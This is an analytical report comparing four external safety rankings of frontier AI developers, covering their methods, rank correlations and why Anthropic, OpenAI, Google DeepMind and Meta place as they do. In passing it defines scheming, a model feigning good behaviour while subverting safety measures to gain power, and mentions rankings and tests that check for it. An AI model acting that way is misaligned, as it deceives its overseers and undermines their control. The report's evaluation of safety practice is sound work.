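# How external safety rankings of AI developers agree and disagree

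## What the rankings measure and how they can be compared

External safety rankings are public scorecards in which outsiders grade AI companies on how they handle the risks of what they build. They focus on frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable available. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, that companies with poor scores may improve to protect their reputations, and can see from the scores what their competitors already do. The researchers also expect regulators, investors and business customers to use the results.

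How much weight such users should give a score depends partly on whether different raters rank the same companies in the same order. Four rankings overlap enough to compare, though their makers aimed to measure rather different things.

### The documents behind the grades

A safety framework is a company's published document on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), governments and industry recognised the importance of these frameworks in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Many frameworks also state how often the company will run its tests and who will check that it follows the policy, which are two of the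 features listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what would count as a violation.

A model card, or system card, is the document a developer publishes with a particular model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. It records what the company did for that model, while a framework sets out what the company commits to do for future models. A rater who reads only frameworks can therefore form quite a different view of the same company from one who reads only model cards.

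Raters also have to decide how to assess open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. Open weights alone don't make a model open source, because the standard definition of open-source AI also asks for information on training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with that information.

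### Four rankings of company practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the four. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Existential safety here means preparedness to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside reviewers, mostly academics, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise.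 Each reviewer decided which indicators within a domain mattered most. FLI converted the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, down to 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. The four indicators of Existential Safety therefore have the same total weight as the ten of Information Sharing. FLI says that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true.

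SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, examines much less material but in more detail. Stelling and colleagues read only published safety frameworks and scored them on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100% (an exemplary treatment), and firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency. The study covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. It therefore excludes Mistral, which signed the commitments but published no framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek,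 which never signed. SaferAI discloses that it helped one of the twelve, the Emirati company G42, to write its framework.

SaferAI's method has also changed. It presented its early ratings, on a scale up to 5, in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. Its first round covered all public documents, including model cards and research papers. It later dropped model cards and research papers because companies vary widely in how much they publish, which could favour the larger ones. FLI dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, but the scores in the study itself are older. Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

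The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), based at Stanford University, measures what companies disclose about their foundation models (general-purpose AI models). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition, from December 2025, which scores companies out of 100 using 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover its distribution and use. A company earns credit for stating how much carbon it emitted in training a model, however large the amount. A few indicators instead give credit for releasing something, including one for making a model's weights openly available. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on themselves; for the other six, the researchers searched for the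 information with some help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand. The scores can't be compared directly with those from earlier editions because the team added indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several existing ones stricter.

AI Lab Watch was the work of one person. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it in April 2024; Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the site as unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In July 2025 it covered seven companies in seven categories, each with a stated weight:

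- risk assessment, 27%
- prevention of scheming, 21%
- support for safety research, 14%
- prevention of misuse, 12%
- preparation for extreme security, 12%
- sharing of information about risks, 8%
- planning, 6%

Scheming is when a model pretends to behave well while working to subvert safety measures and gain power. Stein-Perlman called his scores and weights "largely judgment calls". He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect anything the companies have done since.

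| Ranking | What it examines | Who judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Procedures, documents and disclosures, with some model test results | Seven outside reviewers | A+ to F, converted to 4.3–0 |
| Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | Four researchers | 0–100%, fixed weights |
| Wan and colleagues for the FMTI | Disclosures about a company and its flagship model | A university research team | 0–100 points |
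| AI Lab Watch | Procedures and plans, as far as public information shows them | One researcher | 0–100%, fixed weights |

The four rankings are not fully independent. For its Safety Frameworks domain, FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though FLI's own reviewers assign the grades. For Existential Safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research. If FLI and SaferAI both put a company near the top, that may be partly because their reviewers saw the same evidence. FLI does not report drawing on the FMTI in this way, so agreement between those two is better evidence that what they agree on is true.

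### Grades, ranks and the behaviour of models

FLI asks its reviewers to grade each company against a scale that describes levels of performance, so every company could pass or every company could fail. A rank omits this information because it only shows how a company compares with the others on the list. A company can rank first without doing well, and it can rise two places without changing anything if two competitors get worse.

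Ranks also don't show how far apart the companies' scores are. In FLI's 2026 results, the third and fourth companies are 0.69 points apart on the 4.3-point scale, while the fifth and sixth are 0.01 apart, a gap that a slight change in one reviewer's grading could close.

The rankings' scales are too different for their grades to be compared, though that would be better than comparing only the order of the companies. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set aspirational criteria, so even a hypothetical company that combined the best provisions of all twelve frameworks would score only 54%. Nobody can say what letter grade that would earn from FLI or how many points it would earn from Stanford. All four rankings have only one thing in common, which is that they put the companies in order.

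All four are practice rankings, which rank companies by their policies, disclosures and procedures. A behaviour ranking ranks models by how they act in safety tests, for example by how often they help with a dangerous request. The two kinds of ranking can disagree in either direction. For example, a company with an excellent policy might ship a model that gives in to a persistent user. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that FLI's grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs. FLI's grades do partly reflect model behaviour, since four of its 37 indicators are results from published model tests.

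### A number for agreement

A rank correlation expresses how closely two rankings put the same companies in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (the exact reverse). To calculate it, take only the companies that both raters cover, number them afresh from 1 to n on each list, and find for each company the difference d between its two places. Then

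ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Squaring makes one large displacement count for more than several small ones. Four invented companies will show how it works.

| Company | Place with rater 1 | Place with rater 2 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| Birch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 3 | 4 | -1 | 1 |
| Dogwood | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 4, and n(n² − 1) is 4 × 15 = 60, so the coefficient is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The raters disagree about the place of every company, but the coefficient is still fairly high because they both rank Alder and Birch above Cedar and Dogwood. If Cedar and Dogwood are removed from the list, the coefficient drops to −1. A ranking that includes a few obvious laggards will therefore tend to agree well with other rankings, even if the raters disagree completely about the order of the leaders.

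(If two companies tie, each gets the average of the places they occupy together, and the short formula is then only approximate.)

With so few companies, the coefficient is also very imprecise. Counting Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind as one, FLI and the FMTI have eight companies in common, FLI and SaferAI have five, and every other pair of rankings has six. Only five companies appear in all four rankings: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, eight have a coefficient of 0.8 or more with any given list, so two random orderings would agree that well about one time in fifteen. If two lists of five match exactly, swapping two neighbours on one of them lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.9, and such a swap could result from a hundredth of a point. With eight companies, the same swap lowers it by about 0.02. Coefficients of 0.9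 and 0.7 across five companies therefore don't show clearly different degrees of agreement.

Different end dates also make the rankings harder to compare. FLI's evidence runs to June 2026, while AI Lab Watch stopped in September 2025. If a company changed its practices in between, the rankings would appear to disagree even if both raters had judged it correctly at the time.

### Scope, measurement and weight

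The coefficient measures how much the rankings disagree but does not show why. Researchers who study ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct attribute such disagreement to differences in scope, measurement and weight, and the same categories apply to rankings of AI developers.

Scope is what a rater counts. The FMTI includes the water a company uses to train its model, and FLI includes the military use of its products; SaferAI includes neither. Stelling and colleagues place Meta and Google DeepMind in a different order than other raters do. They attribute the difference to scope, since the other raters also consider model cards and research output, while SaferAI considers only what the framework commits the company to do.

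Measurement is how a rater scores something that other raters also count. For tests by outside experts before a model's release, for example, Wan and colleagues ask whether the developer discloses who carried them out, while FLI asks whether independent experts had meaningful access to the model. A company that names its testers but gives them only two days with a restricted version could satisfy Wan and colleagues but not FLI. Even when raters ask the same question of the same document, one may judge it "partially addressed" and another "moderately addressed", which are worth 25% and 50% on SaferAI's scale.

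A category's weight is its share of the total score. Openness makes up the whole of the FMTI, Information Sharing makes up a sixth of FLI's overall score, and the nearest category at AI Lab Watch makes up 8%. A difference in weights can reverse the order of two companies even when their category scores stay the same. Suppose one company scores 80 for disclosure and 40 for testing, and another scores 30 and 70. If the two categories count equally, the first company leads by 60 to 50. If testing counts for four fifths of the total, the second company leads by 62 to 48.

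People who notice that two rankings differ usually ask whether the raters had different evidence, used different criteria, or held different values. These roughly correspond to differences in measurement, scope, and weight, respectively. But a choice of scope can also reflect a value, because leaving a topic out gives it a weight of zero. Or it may only reflect a lack of data. FLI leaves out how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose it, so the omission doesn't show that FLI thinks such protection is unimportant. A difference in measurement can also hide a dispute over criteria, if two raters have read the same evidence and one requires more for a good mark.

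How well a reader can separate the three causes depends on what the rater publishes. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch publish their weights, so a reader can change them and see whether the order changes. FLI's reviewers each apply their own weights, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. A low domain grade from FLI may therefore reflect a harsh reading of the evidence or a strong view about which indicator matters most.

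## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: the recurring top three

Among the five developers that all four rankings cover, Anthropic always comes first, and xAI comes last in each rater's latest results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind take second and third place, in either order, in three of the four rankings. The exception is SaferAI, which scores Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind.

Anthropic also led FLI's first edition in December 2024, though only with a C. The other five companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai) got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

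### The scores

The table below gives the results since 2025. The older FLI column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). *Top AI Companies Have 'Unacceptable' Risk Management, Studies Say* (Perrigo, 2025) reported SaferAI's July 2025 scores, and the next column has the slightly later scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | FLI, Dec 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, later study | AI Lab Watch, six categories | FMTI, Dec 2025 (place among 13) |
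|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | 35% | 34% | 25.4 | 4th |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 33% | 15.8 | 7th |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 20% | 19.4 | 5th |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 22% | 21% | 5.5 | 9th |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | – | – | – | 10th |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 18% | 16% | 2.2 | 12th (tied) |
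| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | – | – | 1.5 | 8th |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | – | – | – | 11th |

Each AI Lab Watch figure is the sum of a company's scores in six of the site's seven categories, using Stein-Perlman's weights. OpenAI's 15.8, for example, is the sum of 0.27 × 34 for risk assessment, 0.21 × 3 for scheming, 0.14 × 35 for safety research, 0.12 × 9 for misuse, and zero for security and planning. The seventh category, sharing information about risks, could add at most 8 points to any company's total. Stelling and colleagues quote the site's full totals for Google DeepMind (20%) and Meta (5%), and both are close to the sums in the table.

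The FMTI column gives ranks because a rank correlation uses only ranks. The December 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results.

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C in FLI's index looks worse than it is. Its score fell by 0.03, which happened to take it below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. (The text of the 2026 report still calls the grade a C+, though its table has a C.)

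None of these scores is good in absolute terms. FLI gave no company more than a C+ in either edition, and Perrigo reports that no company did better than "weak" on SaferAI's scale in July 2025.

FLI's scores show a clear gap below the top three. In December 2025, third place was 0.91 points ahead of xAI in fourth. Cumming (2025) announced in FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that the top performers were pulling further ahead. By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and cut the gap to 0.69. But the companies below Meta lost ground, and across the eight companies in both editions, the difference between the top three's average and the other five's grew from 1.28 to 1.48.

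### Agreement about the top, disagreement below it

FLI and the FMTI make the most useful pair to compare, since they have eight companies in common and FLI does not report using the FMTI's evidence. Numbering those eight afresh gives these places:

| Company | FLI, July 2026 | FMTI, Dec 2025 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
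| Meta | 4 | 5 | -1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | -1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | -2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 18, and n(n² − 1) is 8 × 63 = 504, so the coefficient is 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79.

Most of this apparently strong agreement comes from the top three. Without them, FLI's order is Meta, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, while the FMTI's is DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, xAI. The squared rank differences are 1, 1, 4, 9 and 1, which total 16, so the coefficient is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2.

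FLI and the FMTI agree only a little more than they would if they shared nothing but a top three. Suppose two raters put the same three companies at the top, but each orders those three, and the other five, at random. For a group of m companies, the squared differences in rank add up on average to m(m² − 1)/6, which is 4 for the top three and 20 for the other five. The average coefficient would then be 1 − (6 × 24)/504, or about 0.71, compared with the actual 0.79.

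The raters' agreement on the top three is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 56 ways to choose three companies out of eight, so two raters choosing at random would pick the same three one time in 56.

FLI's own order below the top three is no more stable over time. For the eight companies in both of its last two editions (December 2025 and July 2026), the coefficient is again 0.79, but for the lower five it is only 0.1. In December those five were within 0.19 points of one another, so modest changes in grading or conduct were enough to reorder them. An investor could reasonably use these rankings to distinguish OpenAI's practices from Mistral's, but they are much less useful for distinguishing DeepSeek's from xAI's.

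The comparison between FLI and SaferAI covers only five companies. In December 2025, FLI ranked them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta. In July 2025, SaferAI ranked them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. The squared differences add up to 6, so the coefficient is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. This is rather weak evidence, because 14 of the 120 possible orders (about 12%) would agree at least that well. With FLI's July 2026 order, the coefficient rises to 0.9, entirely because Meta and xAI swapped places.

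SaferAI's scores also have their gap in a different place, after the top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are more than ten points above Meta, while Google DeepMind's 20% is close to the median of 18% for all twelve companies in the study. G42, which had SaferAI's help with its framework, comes third with 24%.

In the FMTI, OpenAI is directly above DeepSeek, and both belong to a middle group of seven companies with an average score of 36. The group also includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Wan and colleagues point out that these four and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The order within the group is recent. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta was first and OpenAI second in 2023. By 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second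 to last, while Anthropic had climbed to second.

### How much agreement survives shared evidence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes some material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, which could make the raters look more unanimous than they are. If we leave out the two domains that use this material, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, FLI's July 2026 letter grades in the other four average 2.83 for Anthropic, 2.25 for OpenAI, 2.18 for Google DeepMind, 1.15 for Meta and below 0.9 for every other company. The small difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind means little, because letter grades are coarser than the averages behind them. Only Alibaba and Z.ai change places, and the correlation between FLI and the FMTI stays at 0.79 because the FMTI does not cover Z.ai.

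Another check is to compare all four raters on the five companies that they all cover, using the July 2026 edition of FLI's index:

| | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | FMTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SaferAI | | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| AI Lab Watch | | | 1.0 |

FLI's order is equally close to SaferAI's, AI Lab Watch's and the FMTI's, whereas it should be closer to the first two if borrowed evidence explained the agreement. Only AI Lab Watch and the FMTI match perfectly, although AI Lab Watch is about preventing catastrophes and the FMTI covers matters as far from that as carbon emissions and data workers' pay. The match isn't quite certain, since OpenAI would pass Google DeepMind in AI Lab Watch's order if OpenAI had scored about half marks or more for sharing information. AI Lab Watch's order would then match FLI's exactly, and its coefficient with the FMTI would be 0.9.

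FLI's reviewers also made their own judgements about the evidence SaferAI supplied. In July 2026 they gave Google DeepMind's safety framework a C and Meta's a C-, whereas SaferAI had scored Meta's higher in 2025. But both companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments.

The four ratings also depend on one another in a way these checks can't remove, because all the raters rely heavily on what companies publish. A company that publishes a lot will tend to do well with all of them, whether or not its practices are safer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

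FLI's Current Harms domain depends less on a company's own documents, because it includes model test results and reported incidents. The top three lead here too, but not by much. In July 2026 Anthropic had a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a C, and Z.ai and Alibaba had a C-. In Risk Assessment, where reviewers depend on companies to describe their own tests, the top three all had a C+ and the two Chinese companies had an F. Some of the gap between the leaders and the Chinese developers probably comes from how much they publish.

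### How secure Anthropic's lead is

FLI's grades for the top three show where Anthropic is ahead. Each cell gives the December 2025 grade, then the July 2026 grade.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B, C+ | B, C+ | C+, C+ |
| Current Harms | C+, B- | C-, C | C, C |
| Safety Frameworks | C+, B- | C+, C+ | C+, C |
| Existential Safety | D, D+ | D, D+ | D, D |
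| Governance and Accountability | B-, B | C+, C | C-, C- |
| Information Sharing | A-, B+ | B, B- | C, B- |

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind received a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain in either edition. In July 2026, however, OpenAI had a slightly higher average score in Risk Assessment, one of the averages behind the letter grades. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests of whether models scheme and whether they can do AI research autonomously. OpenAI was also the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to its internal use of a model. The disclosure reflected poorly on OpenAI because the outside tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

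Anthropic's lead over OpenAI doesn't depend much on how a rater weights the categories. At AI Lab Watch, Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in all six of the categories counted above. In the FMTI, Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, as well as others that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions were a reward scheme for people who report flaws in the company's AI and a policy on keeping and deleting data. OpenAI could score higher than Anthropic in the FMTI only if a rater gave those two indicators enormous weight.

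Anthropic did this in the FMTI without submitting a report on itself, while OpenAI and Google submitted theirs. Companies that prepared their own reports generally scored much higher, so extra effort to please the raters is unlikely to explain Anthropic's place.

SaferAI is the only rater whose ranking depends on how the dimensions are weighted. OpenAI beat Anthropic in two of the four dimensions that Stelling and colleagues scored: identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analysing and evaluating them (28% to 21%). Anthropic led slightly in treating risks (41% to 38%) and by much more in governance (49% to 35%), partly because it was the only company to document a role similar to an executive risk officer. Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%.

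Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development in its newer framework, which those scores don't cover. FLI's reviewers graded the company after that change and still gave it the highest mark for safety frameworks.

### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind trade places

FLI and SaferAI rank OpenAI above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the FMTI rank Google DeepMind higher. The reasons differ by rater.

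At AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind leads OpenAI by 3.6 points over the six categories. It gains 2.4 points on safety research, where it scored 52% and OpenAI 35%, and another 1.6 on planning, where Stein-Perlman (2025) gave it 26% and OpenAI 0%. OpenAI did better at assessing risks and preventing misuse, and it leads by 0.3 points over the four categories other than research and planning.

SaferAI gives no credit for research. It scored OpenAI 13 points higher than Google DeepMind. Governance accounts for 6 of those points, with OpenAI at 35% and Google DeepMind at 11%. Stelling and colleagues object to the wording of Google DeepMind's framework, which relies on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They credit its breadth, since it was the only framework to cover all four risk areas they suggest: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation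 and the automation of AI research. Even so, OpenAI scored 63% for classifying known risks and Google DeepMind 43%, partly because OpenAI divides the risks of autonomous AI into more specific categories.

FLI's reviewers found similar weaknesses in Google DeepMind's governance. They found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement, and found no provision for an audit. But OpenAI's governance has a comparable flaw, because its leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. FLI also counts research and other evidence from outside the frameworks. Google DeepMind is therefore much closer to OpenAI in FLI's index, 0.27 points behind in July 2026.

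Google's better place in the FMTI reflects OpenAI's decline more than any new openness at Google. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, OpenAI lost 14 points and Google lost 6. The stricter 2025 indicators applied to both companies. Stanford CRFM reports that neither company earned any points for basic information about its model, such as its size and architecture.

Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 before publishing the model's safety documentation. That July, SaferAI scored Google at 20%, behind Meta's 22%. The late documentation could not have directly lowered Google's score, because SaferAI was by then scoring only safety frameworks. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. The late publication and the low score may still be indirectly connected, since a loosely worded framework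 leaves a company more freedom to publish late without breaking its own rules.

The delay also did not prevent Google from ranking above OpenAI in the FMTI, which does count what companies disclose about particular models. The FMTI mostly records whether information is public when the researchers score a company, so a document published late can still earn credit.

SaferAI's earlier results fit Campos's explanation. In October 2024, before SaferAI stopped counting model cards and research papers, Google ranked above OpenAI, but by July 2025 OpenAI had moved ahead. Only Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell between the rounds, and these were also the two companies that AI Lab Watch scored highest for safety research. The narrower scope probably explains part of the change, although SaferAI also revised its criteria and companies revised their frameworks in that time.

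Google DeepMind's ranking below Meta is much less secure than its ranking below OpenAI. In the later SaferAI study, it scores only one point less than Meta overall. Meta is ahead in identifying risks (23% against 22%), analysing them (27% against 21%) and governance (15% against 11%), while Google DeepMind is ahead in treating risks (27% against 20%). If risk treatment counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would pass Meta. It would also pass Meta if the scorers raised its rating from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" on three of the 65 criteria, since each such change on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to the total. OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind in all four dimensions, so no choice of weights would reverse their order.

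## Meta: from first to last and back to the middle

Meta's rank has changed the most among the five companies that all four rankings cover. It led the first edition of the FMTI in 2023, came last in FLI's first index a year later, and had risen to fourth in FLI's index by July 2026.

| Date | Ranking | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | FMTI | 54 points, 1st of 10 |
| May 2024 | FMTI | 60 points |
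| December 2024 | FLI | F, last of 6 |
| Summer 2025 | FLI | 5th |
| July 2025 | SaferAI | 22%, 3rd |
| Mid-2025 | AI Lab Watch | 5% |
| December 2025 | FMTI | 31 points, 9th of 13 |
| December 2025 | FLI | D (1.10), 6th of 8 |
| July 2026 | FLI | D+ (1.32), 4th of 9 |

Changes over time explain only some of this movement. Among the five shared companies in the second half of 2025, Meta came third in SaferAI's ranking, fourth in AI Lab Watch's and the FMTI's, and fifth in FLI's.

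### Llama 2 and Llama 4

The FMTI scores each company on its flagship model, which for Meta in 2023 was Llama 2. Meta scored 54 points, the highest of any company that year, against an average of 37. Llama 2 was an open-weight model, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that all three companies with open flagship models finished in the top four. These companies did especially well on disclosures about what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power.

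Meta earned most of its points by publishing documents about Llama 2 as well as the model itself, since a model's weights don't reveal how much its data workers earned or how many chips trained it. The Llama 2 technical report, for example, listed three kinds of risky request that Meta had considered: help with crime, hateful or harmful content, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice.

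Meta's score rose to 60 in May 2024. Bommasani and colleagues scored Llama 2 again, on the same 100 indicators and with the same thresholds, so neither a new model nor easier criteria can explain the rise. But in 2023 they had searched for the information themselves, and in 2024 they asked the companies to report on each indicator. Every company that took part disclosed something new. Meta gained only 6 points, while the eight companies in both editions gained 19 on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 and overtook Meta.

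The table below gives the scores of the six companies that appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

By the 2025 edition, Meta's flagship was Llama 4, and Meta had not published a technical report for it. Wan and colleagues name several things that Meta had disclosed in 2024 but did not disclose for Llama 4:

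- which behaviours the model should allow, restrict or refuse
- what instructions Meta gave to the people who created training data
- what stages the training went through
- what the objective of each stage was
- how many chips Meta used

On the last point, Meta's answer became longer but less informative. In 2024 it said it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million hours of computation on H100 chips, which could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 5,000 for two.

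Llama 4 was still an open-weight model, and Meta did relatively well on the indicators that tend to go with openness. It earned three of the four points for information about the model itself, while Google and OpenAI earned none. Unlike Google and Amazon, it also disclosed how much carbon it had emitted in training (an estimated 1,999 tonnes). But it earned only one of the five points for disclosures about the model's risks and none of the five for the safeguards added in training. Meta's score fell despite the open weights because it published less about how it had built and tested the model.

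Meta can't attribute its low score to researchers overlooking something, either, because it wrote its own report for the 2025 edition. Its score was the lowest of the seven companies that did so. Every company could also respond to its initial scores before publication, and the companies gained about 10 points on average then.

### How much of the fall came from new criteria

Meta's fall of 29 points probably overstates how much less it disclosed, because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones, and only 9 were unchanged. The unchanged indicators can account for at most 9 of the lost points. The other 20 or more depend on indicators the team added, removed or revised, so Meta may have lost them because it disclosed less or because the researchers asked for more.

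Some of the adapted indicators were stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even incompletely. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

Three groups of indicators covered subjects that earlier editions had left out: monitoring after release, accountability within the company, and the model's cost together with how the company organises the staff who build it. Meta satisfied 2 of the 12 indicators in these groups. At its 2024 rate of 60%, it would have earned about 7 points. The new subjects therefore lowered Meta's score by roughly 5 points, which could have happened without Meta becoming any more secretive.

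We can also estimate the effect of the new criteria from the other five companies in the table above, which lost 7 points on average, ranging from 2 for Amazon to 14 for OpenAI. If the new criteria lowered Meta's score by the same 7 points, the remaining 22 points of its drop came from Meta's own choices.

This estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Some of the other five had also become less open. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The criteria alone may therefore have lowered a typical company's score by less than 7 points, which would make Meta's own share larger. But the new criteria may have covered more of Meta's weak points than other companies', which would make its share smaller. The new criteria didn't lower every company's score, since IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to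 businesses, gained 16.

Most of Meta's fall remains when it is compared with the same companies in both years, which is fairer than comparing it with each edition's average. Meta went from 2 points above the average in 2024 to about 10 below it in 2025, a relative fall of only 12 points. This makes the decline look smaller because the 2025 edition added xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all scored below the average and pulled it down.

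Meta went from first to last among the six companies. This change in rank is easier to interpret than its change in score, because all the companies faced the same new indicators in 2025.

### Why SaferAI ranked Meta higher

SaferAI rated Meta higher in July 2025 than in October 2024 because of Meta's safety framework, even though Meta's disclosures about its models were getting worse. By July, SaferAI had narrowed its ratings to safety frameworks, so the lack of a technical report on Llama 4 could not count against Meta. Meta came third, just ahead of Google DeepMind, whose framework contained few firm commitments.

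AI Lab Watch gave Meta only 5% at about the same time. The two results are compatible because SaferAI scored what Meta had written about identifying and managing risks in general, while Stein-Perlman also looked for evidence that Meta tested its models well, prepared for scheming and supported safety research. A company can write a reasonable account of which risks it will look for before it has done much of this work.

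Even in SaferAI's ranking, third place did not mean that Meta had a strong framework. Meta's lowest score in the later study was for governance, which includes deciding who is responsible for a risk and who checks their work.

### Meta's recovery in FLI's index

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in FLI's index between December 2025 and July 2026. Its December score would have been enough for fourth place in July, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that score.

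Meta's score is better evidence that the company changed. It rose by 0.22, and Meta was the only one of the eight companies in both editions whose score rose. A new reviewer had joined the panel, but a more lenient panel should have raised other companies' scores too.

Revised indicators are also an unlikely explanation. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, both in Current Harms. One covers serious safety incidents and the company's response to them, and the other covers military use. Meta has had several incidents involving its products and, like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has dropped its earlier ban on military use. If the two new indicators affected Meta's score, they probably lowered it.

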